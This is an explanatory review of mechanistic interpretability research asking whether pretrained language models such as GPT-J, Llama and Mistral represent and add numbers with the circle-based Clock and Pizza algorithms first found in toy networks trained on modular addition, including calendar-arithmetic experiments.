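# Do pretrained language models use the arithmetic algorithms first found in toy networks?

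## Modular addition in toy networks, and what would count as finding it again

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what procedure a trained neural network uses to produce its answers, by studying its weights and internal activity. Arithmetic is a popular test case because anyone can check the answers and mathematicians already understand the possible procedures. In 2023, researchers analyzed small networks they had trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. These toy networks place numbers on circles and add them by combining angles. Pretrained language models, which learn to predict the next piece of general text, can also add, without being trained specifically to do so. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) claims that several of them use a form of the same method. To judge that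 claim, we need to know precisely what the toy networks do.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the toy networks and language models in this line of work are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are chunks such as a word, a piece of a word or a short number. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of a hundred to several thousand values.

That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP to it.

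Attention heads move information between positions. In the prompt "7 + 8 =", the model must produce the answer at the equals sign, but the information about the 7 is at the 7's own position. A head at the equals sign assigns a weight to every earlier position and copies a weighted mixture of the information at those positions.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A common choice is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

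Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the last vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the network's answer.

### The Clock algorithm

Modular addition, written (a + b) mod p, gives the remainder when a + b is divided by p. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because (10 + 3) mod 12 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. Each number was entered as a separate symbol, so the input contained no digits and no indication that 14 is next to 15.

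The network first memorised its training pairs and failed on all the others. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did its accuracy on unseen pairs climb to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what it had learned. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The procedure runs as follows:

- The embedding maps a to the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
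- The attention and MLP layers combine the two points by the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point at the summed angle.
- The output weights give every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c equals a + b mod p.
- The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

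Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, later gave this procedure its usual name, the Clock algorithm.

For example, 7 + 8 mod 10 can be computed on a circle of period 10, where each step is 36°. The number 7 is at 252°, with cosine −0.31 and sine −0.95. The number 8 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The cosine addition identity gives (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95), which is about −1. The sine addition identity gives (−0.95)(0.31) + (−0.31)(−0.95), which is 0. The point with cosine −1 and sine 0 is at 180°, five steps around the circle, so this method gives the correct answer, 5, without carrying a digit or producing the number 15.

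The correct answer, 5, wins by a small margin. It scores 1, but 4 and 6 each score 0.81 because they are only one step away. Adding the scores from a second circle widens the gap. On that circle each number advances by 108° instead of 36°, so neighbouring numbers land far apart. The combined score for 5 is 2, and no other candidate scores above 0.5. With p = 113, one circle is not enough, because some wrong answer always scores within 0.002 of the right one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, the number of frequencies, and so of circles, needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The paper's trained networks followed that curve closely.

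### How researchers establish such a thing

Nearly all the evidence, for both toy networks and language models, comes from a few methods. One is the Fourier spectrum, which takes the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on in numerical order and measures how much of their variation a wave of each frequency accounts for. A peak at one frequency is called a Fourier spike. Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113 had appreciable strength in the embedding, and that later parts of the network made substantial use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wave of frequency 14 completes 14 cycles over 113 numbers, so its period is about 8.1.

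Principal component analysis (PCA) requires no assumptions about waves. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotting the vectors along the first two gives the two-dimensional plot that captures the most variation. In many toy networks, the numbers form a ring in this plot.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a probe as a simple predictor, often linear, that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's internal vectors. For example, they might train a probe to tell odd numbers from even ones. Its success would show that the vectors contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

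All three of these methods only observe the network, so researchers have to intervene to find out what affects its answer. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction and measure how much worse the network performs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the usual replacements for the removed value as zero, an average, a random value, or the value from another input. The choice can matter, since a zero may never have occurred at that point in the network during training.

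Activation patching is a more targeted method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as a technique to "overwrite some activations during a model run with cached activations from a previous run". *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If pasting an activation from the first prompt into a run on the second moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the difference between the prompts. For arithmetic, one could paste an activation from "7 + 8 =" into a run on "3 + 8 =" and look for a shift from 11 to 15. The literature also calls this technique causal tracing or interchange intervention. A finer version, path patching, replaces only what one chosen component sends to another, as defined in *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments.

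For the toy network, the observations and the interventions agree, and very few claims about language models have evidence this complete. Nanda and colleagues showed that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, make up almost the whole map from MLP neurons to logits. Along those directions, the MLP's output follows cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which account for 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) terms explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

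The pattern also holds across different types of network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained one transformer and two plain MLPs on addition modulo 97 and took the Fourier spectrum of each embedding. Five frequencies, including the constant term, held 98.5% of the spectrum's energy in the transformer and roughly 75% in the MLPs. The study used one random seed per network, but its results fit the earlier ones.

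### The Pizza variant, and a dispute about the Clock

Two networks can both represent numbers on a circle but use different algorithms to add them. Zhong and colleagues trained two nearly identical transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights fixed to be constant. Constant attention removes the easiest way for a transformer to multiply one input by another, and the Clock identities consist of such products. Both networks learned circles and reached full accuracy, but the constant-attention network followed a procedure that the team named the Pizza algorithm.

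The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, the midpoint between 7 (at 252°) and 8 (at 288°) lies in the direction 270°. The pair 1 and 4, at 36° and 144°, has the same answer, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 90°. All pairs whose sum is 5 mod 10 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. Doubling the midpoint's angle also gives the answer, since 270° doubled is 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of 5. For this the network needs absolute values, each of which can be computed with two ReLU neurons.

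The Pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 7, although the answers are 7 and 9. The Pizza score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock score times a factor that approaches zero as the inputs approach opposite positions. Using several circles helps because inputs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network's embedding to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

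That extra factor allows a test, since a Pizza network's outputs should be more confident for some pairs than others, depending on the distance between a and b. The constant-attention network showed this pattern. The comparison also shows that the wrong formula can fit well, which matters when fitting formulas to language models. With a single circle isolated in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained 75%.

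Circles are also less universal than summaries of this literature tend to imply. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a study of the geometry of learned representations, calls the two-dimensional circle a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. But Zhong and colleagues trained transformers under varied settings, and of the one-layer models that reached full accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that passed their test for circularity. Among deeper models that reached full accuracy, the share was around 10% or lower. The test was strict and many of the settings were unusual, so these results do little to refute the regularity, but they do show that a network can solve the task perfectly with number embeddings shaped like lines or tangled curves.

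Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had published, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and ran PCA on the neurons' inputs. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and plotting them gave the same filled disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. They found the same result in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the pure Clock, in which the angles are already added before the MLP, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

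They also dispute a detail in Nanda and colleagues' account. In their analysis, a first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. Part of the disagreement may come from where each team measured. Nanda's figures describe neurons after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates product terms by itself. Either way, the final logits peak at the right remainder and trace something close to a circle of sums, so the doubt is about how the network computes them.

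"Clock" has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, a network represents two numbers, a and b, as angles and computes the sine and cosine of the summed angle by any method. In the strict sense, it must do this by multiplying the sines and cosines of the two angles as the trigonometric identities prescribe, and the result must not depend on how far apart a and b are. Most of these toy networks fit the loose sense, but hardly any may fit the strict one.

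### Why training produced circles, and why ordinary addition is different

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalised without it or a similar pressure. In their main run, the circle mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, well before test accuracy jumped. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers. A common explanation is that training favours the general solution because it produces larger logits with weights of the same size. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) traces this idea to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023).

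Efficiency alone does not explain why training settles on a solution made of waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed simple two-layer networks and showed that frequencies compete inside each neuron during training. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows faster than the others until it is the only one left. Each trained neuron still gives a noisy, biased signal, and the network gets the right answer because these errors cancel across many neurons with the same frequency and evenly spread phases. Even in a toy network, the trigonometry therefore describes the neurons as a group much better than it describes any single neuron. The theory is also still incomplete. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that the ability of waves to represent modular addition does not imply that training must find them,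 and that earlier theory assumed the wave basis from the start.

Modular addition is itself periodic. Modulo 113, the number after 112 is 0, so a circle is the natural shape for representing the numbers.

Ordinary addition requires the full sum rather than a remainder. For 7 + 8 = 15, the period-10 circle from the worked example gives only the last digit, 5. Circles of period 2 and 5 add no information, because the last digit already determines the remainders modulo 2 and 5. A circle of period 100 separates 15 from 25, but its steps are only 3.6° wide, so 15 and 16 nearly coincide, and 115 lands exactly on 15. A model that adds ordinary numbers with circles therefore also needs some record of rough size, such as a position along a line.

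Some periods make sense after the fact. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the units digit repeats every ten numbers and that evenness, with period 2, is useful for many tasks. These are periods of decimal notation, whereas the toy network's periods were fractions of 113 that random initialisation helped to select, and none of them equals 10. A code's usefulness for addition also does not show that addition produced it in a model trained on text, because the way numbers occur in writing could have produced it on its own.

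### Five points of comparison

The claim that a language model adds the way the toy networks do combines five separate claims, and some could be true of a given model while others are false.

1. Representation. The toy networks put numbers on a few circles, each with a definite period. A match requires spikes at definite periods, with the numbers in their proper places round each circle, and a ring-shaped plot by itself is weak evidence of that. Even a perfect match here leaves the procedure open, since the Clock and the Pizza start from the same circles.

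2. Operation. Somewhere between the inputs and the answer, the code for a and the code for b have to become a code for a + b. The evidence needed is a set of components whose output follows the summed angle, along with a comparison against rival formulas, given how well the Clock formula fitted a network that was running the Pizza.

3. Readout. In the toy networks each candidate's logit is a sum of cosines of its distance from the right answer. This leaves a fingerprint. A language model that read its answer off a period-10 circle would raise the logits of 5, 25 and 35 along with that of 15, and would need something else to pick between them.

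4. Causal use. Deleting the circles should ruin the sums and spare unrelated abilities. Replacing the code for one number by the code for another should change the answer to the one that the new number calls for. The toy network of Nanda and colleagues passed the deletion test about as clearly as a network can.

5. Origin. A wrap-around task and a penalty on large weights account for much of the toy result. A language model trained on ordinary text had no wrap-around task of that kind to push it towards circles, so even an identical mechanism would need its own explanation.

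## Periodic and linear structure in the number representations of pretrained models

GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 361. Researchers can therefore easily inspect its number representations by taking one vector per number. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly studied GPT-J and repeated part of the work on Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, two models of similar size. They took the vectors from the residual stream after layer 0, the first layer, because earlier research had shown that this layer matters for numerical tasks.

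### The spectrum and its peaks

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, write the calculation behind a Fourier spectrum as

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

Here e(n) is the vector for the number n, N is the count of numbers, and ν is the frequency in cycles per number, so the period is 1/ν. The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine. For each coordinate of the vectors, the sum is large when the values oscillate at frequency ν and close to zero otherwise. Squaring the magnitudes of these sums and adding them over all coordinates gives the power at that frequency. For example, a coordinate that equals 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones has all its power at ν = 1/2, a period of 2.

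Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the magnitudes over the coordinates instead of adding their squares. They found high-frequency peaks in GPT-J at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with many low-frequency components.

The three peaks are less independent than they look. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers can have power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, because waves with these periods all complete a whole number of cycles in ten steps. Vectors that depended on the last digit in almost any way could therefore produce all three peaks. The spectrum shows that GPT-J's vectors carry information about the last digit, but not that they arrange the digits in circles.

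The result also depends on how many numbers are analyzed. The transform only tests waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the range, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 360 numbers because 360 has many divisors. With 361 numbers, the peak at period 2 disappeared. Since 361 is odd, none of the tested waves then has a period of exactly 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this sensitivity a limitation, but kept period 2 because it mattered in their later interventions.

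Low-frequency power is even harder to interpret, because a code that grows with the number and never repeats also produces a lot of it.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at the same three periods as in GPT-J across models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. They also showed that a model can have such a peak without any usable structure behind it. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. They applied PCA and then a Fourier transform to each model's number embeddings and listed its 63 strongest frequencies. All eight lists were identical, which was not true of lists made from randomly chosen tokens.

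### The generalized helix

Subhash Kantamneni, in a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that it is unclear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from Fourier features alone. He and Tegmark therefore added a linear term, and PCA gave them some support: for the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component of GPT-J's vectors is close to a straight line. Their proposal for the vector h(a) that represents a number a is

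h(a) = C · B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

C is a matrix with nine columns, one for each function in B, and each column is a direction in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring, if it has one circle and one line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix when several circles share one line.

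Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it on prompts of the form a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99. The vector at a's token cannot depend on b, which comes later in the text, so there are only 100 different vectors. They first used PCA to reduce these to 100 dimensions, which loses no information with so few vectors. Then they used linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best predicts the reduced vectors from the nine functions, and reversed the PCA step to obtain C. Only eight of the functions contribute, because sin(2πa/2) is zero at every whole number, which leaves the "circle" of period 2 as just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

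The table shows where three numbers belong on each part of the helix.

| Part of the helix | 17 | 67 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, T = 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| Circle, T = 5 | 144° | 144° | 216° |
| Circle, T = 10 | 252° | 252° | 288° |
| Circle, T = 100 | 61.2° | 241.2° | 64.8° |
| Line | 17 | 67 | 18 |

The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 put 17 and 67 at the same point, along with every other number that ends in 7. The circle of period 100 puts them on opposite sides, and the line puts them 50 steps apart, so either one can separate them. The circles with shorter periods are better at separating 17 and 18. These numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, where a little noise could swap them, but they are 36° apart on the circle of period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

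A model could in principle add using the line alone, since the sum of two numbers' positions on it gives the position of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-J's line is precise enough. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of the number vectors, with an R² of 0.997, and then added numbers by adding their positions on that line. For sums with answers up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Over the range 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6, but exact addition needs errors below one half. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles act as a kind of error correction.

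### How well supported is the period of 100?

Of the four periods, 100 has the weakest support from inspection. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they are cautious about low-frequency components and chose T = 100 partly for its large magnitude and partly because our number system has base 10. Their spectrum could not have identified this exact period, since 100 does not divide 360 and the nearest waves tested have periods of 90 and 120. The fit does not establish the period either, because the numbers from 0 to 99 go round a circle of period 100 exactly once. The data therefore contain no repetition, and any smooth loop would fit about as well. The fitted direction for the sine of period 100 also overlaps with the direction for the line, although most of the other directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

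Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the large circle is smooth. They fitted a helix with T = 100 to all the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 onto it. Each landed close to its correct position, with 93 falling between 89 and 95. This is good evidence that GPT-J places two-digit numbers along a continuous curve, but it does not show whether the curve returns to its starting point at 100.

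When Kantamneni and Tegmark ran PCA on GPT-J's representations of the whole range of numbers up to 360, the first principal component jumped sharply at 100. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space and limited their study of addition to two-digit inputs. Other models have a similar boundary. Levy and Geva (2024) found two half-circles in a PCA plot of layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, one of which contains the numbers 0 to 99 (*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*). *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines structural warping at digit-count boundaries and relates it to research on people, whose reaction times when comparing two-digit numbers jump at the boundaries between decades.

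### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva proposed a different account, in which a model stores each decimal digit of a number on its own circle. They first looked at errors, asking Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. If the model added magnitudes with some noise, the most common errors for a sum of 833 should be near misses such as 831, but errors like 823 and 633 were more typical. Comparisons followed the same pattern. When two numbers differed in only one digit, the model picked the larger number 94% of the time if that was the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it compared magnitudes, it should do much better when the numbers differ by several hundred than when they differ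 by one or two.

Levy and Geva then trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and on Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens. A circular probe is a linear map trained to send the model's vector for a number with digit t in base b to the point (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)). Combining one probe per digit gives the whole number. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Most other bases stayed below 20%. Base 5 did better, as expected from vectors with a peak at period 5. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

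Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversing the vector's components along the two directions for one digit. This should change that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The output was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in about half. A comparable edit along a linear direction for the number's value worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore have some influence on the output, but Levy and Geva say the model may also hold other, redundant representations of the number.

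The digit account and the helix both represent the units digit on a circle of period 10, but they differ on the tens digit. In a pure digit code, the numbers from 10 to 19 share one position on the tens circle, and 20 jumps to the next. On the helix's circle of period 100, each number is 3.6° further along than the last. The probes' success is compatible with both. If a probe rotates the smooth circle back by 16.2°, every number from 10 to 19 lands within 16.2° of the position for the digit 1, and the probe misreads the digit only beyond 18°. A probe could therefore read the tens digit from a smooth circle, though a little noise could cause errors at the edges of each range of ten. The probe's mistakes would be more informative than its accuracy, because only a smooth code should lead it to confuse 19 with 20.

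### Linear and logarithmic accounts of size

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used linear probes to predict log₂ of a number rather than the number itself, for numerical stability, because their numbers had between 2 and 10 digits. "Linearly" here means that a weighted sum of the model's activations gives the logarithm, so the result does not support the evenly spaced number line that the title seems to suggest. In Llama 2 and Mistral models, the predictions correlated very well with the true values, yet fewer than half came within 1% of the right number at any layer. Small neural networks used as probes did no better. The first layer mostly reflected how many digits a number had, and the estimate improved in the middle layers.

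The interventions by Zhu and colleagues are consistent with a rough measure of size. Pushing the model's vector along the probe's direction over six consecutive layers made the answer larger in up to 73% of cases, which is a much weaker test than checking for a specific answer. When they instead replaced the activation at the 6 in 5678 + 1234 with the activation for a 9, the answer rose by exactly 300, from 6912 to 7212.

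In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) argue that the spacing itself is logarithmic, as some psychologists believe it is in people. They sampled numbers near successive powers of ten, projected the model's vectors onto one direction, and measured the factor β by which the gaps grow from one power to the next. β is 10 if the spacing is even and 1 if it is logarithmic. With the first principal component as the direction, β was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models. With partial least squares, which looks for a direction related to a given target, it ranged from 1.15 to almost 15. The target was the number itself, which pulls the result towards even spacing.

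Longer numbers have more tokens, so the team also repeated the analysis with random letter sequences of matching length as a control. In Pythia-2.8B, β was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers, so at least in that model, some of the apparent compression could come from the length of the text rather than the size of the number.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to reconcile the accounts. In Llama and Mistral models, the distances between number vectors matched differences between the numbers' logarithms better than differences between the numbers themselves at all 16 layers in the main analysis. At Llama's best layers, the rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic pattern and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. Cacioli suggests that the overall geometry is logarithmic but close enough to linear over short ranges for linear probes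 to work, and that digit structure is real but secondary. Digit count explained 8% to 15% of the variance in distances, while the logarithm explained 55% to 63%.

The choice of numbers limits what this result can show about circles. Cacioli tested 26 values between 1 and 1,000, and of the 17 values from 10 upwards, 16 end in 0 and the other is 15. A circle of period 10 puts those 16 numbers at a single point, so even a large circle would add nothing to the distances between them. Cacioli also planned to analyse periodic structure only if the smooth curves fitted badly, and they never did.

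Whatever its exact shape, the magnitude code is too coarse for exact arithmetic. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation. For Mistral 7B, the typical error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and about 19% on scientific papers. For the number 145, a 2.3% error is more than 3, which is enough to get most sums wrong. Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were also right only 50% to 70% of the time on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, although a probe on their internal vectors was right more than 90% of the time.

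### A direct comparison, and an exception

Few researchers have tested the rival codes on the same vectors. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared four probes on the embeddings of 0 to 999 in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were designed for four different codes: linear, logarithmic, sinusoidal (a set of sines and cosines) and binary. Each had to identify numbers not seen in training. The sinusoidal probe was the best in nearly every model, with near-perfect accuracy. As a control, the team shuffled the embeddings, and every probe failed completely. The sinusoidal probe's success is consistent with the weaker results for linear probes, since a smooth magnitude code can give a number's approximate size while the sines and cosines give its exact value. It is not specific evidence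 for the four circles of the helix, because the sinusoidal probe could use many more frequencies.

Štefánik and colleagues later extended this to the inner layers, using numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. Their sinusoidal probes exceeded 80% accuracy at nearly every layer of six models, and most of the weak results were in the first and last layers. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary sentences. This is a reason for caution about the GPT-J helix, which comes from a single arithmetic template.

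OLMo 2 32B was the exception in the first comparison. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did badly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong for inputs below 500, the second-best result of the eight models tested. It may add accurately without periodic number codes, or it may build them in later layers, and the embeddings alone are not enough to tell which. Llama 3 1B provides weak evidence that periodic structure in the embeddings does help with addition. The probe misread four numbers in that model (0, 4, 977 and 999), and when Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

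### How the code compares with the toy networks

Toy networks and pretrained language models both represent numbers with a small set of prominent waves, but the frequencies of those waves have different origins. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks on addition modulo 113 from different random starting points. All of them learned the same kind of algorithm, but the number of key frequencies and their values differed between runs. The task doesn't favour any frequency over another. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by 3, for example, keeps all the sums correct but changes the frequency of each wave. In language models, the same decimal periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear across companies, sizes and architectures, which random initialisation cannot explain.

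The circles also differ in how much of a number they identify. In the toy network, every circle gives each of the 113 numbers its own position, because 113 is prime. In GPT-J, the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 identify only the last digit, so something else must encode the tens. That could be a smooth circle of period 100, a separate circle for the tens digit, a line, or some mixture of these. The toy network has no counterpart to this part of the code, and researchers who have inspected language models agree least about it.

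## Circles for weekdays and months

Days of the week and months of the year wrap around, like the numbers in addition modulo 113, so one circle can give each day or month its own position. "Which day comes two days after Saturday?" is therefore the closest ordinary-language question to the toy networks' task. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for days and months in language models and tested whether two of the models use them to answer such questions.

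### When a feature needs two dimensions

Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents each concept along a single direction, so that one number measures how strongly the concept is present. Engels and colleagues looked for exceptions. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of some dimension to each input in a given set, such as all texts that end with the name of a day. Anyone can plot two unrelated one-dimensional features together and call the result two-dimensional, so they also need a way to exclude such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

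- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places are roughly like this.
- a and b are never active at the same time, as when a model uses a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can do this. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates are not independent and no straight line contains a large share of its points. The coordinates are dependent because, however the axes are rotated, a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

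Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, or how much one reveals about the other, at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index, which means its coordinates are hard to separate, and a low mixture index. Both scores describe only how the points are distributed, so a feature can score as irreducible even if the model never uses it.

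### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. A penalty during training keeps the number of directions in each sum small. Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but then almost every point would need both. An autoencoder with room for more directions spreads them around the circle and uses only those near each point, as one with ten directions did when the team trained it on an artificial circle.

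Neighbouring directions on a circle are similar, so clustering the dictionary by similarity should put them together. The team grouped about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters, and 65,536 directions from layer 8 of Mistral 7B into about 2,700. They rebuilt the activations from each cluster's directions alone and plotted the results with PCA. They inspected roughly 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by eye.

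GPT-2 and Mistral both had circles for days and months in calendar order, and GPT-2 also had one for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, "winter" fell between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to intensity, which set the radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They found few other multidimensional features they could interpret and do not know why, so these circles may be unusual.

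### Arithmetic with the calendar

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They combined seven starting days with durations of one to seven days to make 49 prompts, and twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months to make 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the valid options.

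| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but does no better than guessing at arithmetic with them, so a model can have the representation without being able to do the arithmetic. The two larger models failed on the same problems when they were written in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

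Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were exactly one month too early. A rotation that stopped one step short would produce these errors, but so would counting the starting month as the first, which gives April instead of May for four months from January.

### Replacing one day with another

The main experiment was a form of activation patching at the token for the starting day or month. Engels and colleagues reduced the residual-stream vectors at that token to their first five principal components. They trained a circular probe, of the kind Levy and Geva used for digits, to map the reduced vector for day α to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), with 12 in place of 7 for months. To change Monday to Friday, for example, they set the two coordinates given by the probe to Friday's point on the ideal circle. They replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts, in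 case that part also encoded the day. Friday's point came from the formula rather than from the model's activations on a Friday prompt.

They measured success by taking the logit of the original answer and subtracting the logit of the answer that the new day called for. A negative difference means that the new answer scored higher. They averaged this over 294 substitutions for days and 1,584 for months, at every layer of both larger models, and compared the results with three baselines:

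- replacing the whole vector with the one from a prompt with the other day or month
- replacing only the first five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged
- replacing the whole vector with the average over all prompts

In the early layers, setting the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector. It usually worked better than replacing five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because the untouched part of the vector could still carry the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the final token, so later changes at the day's own position come too late to affect the answer.

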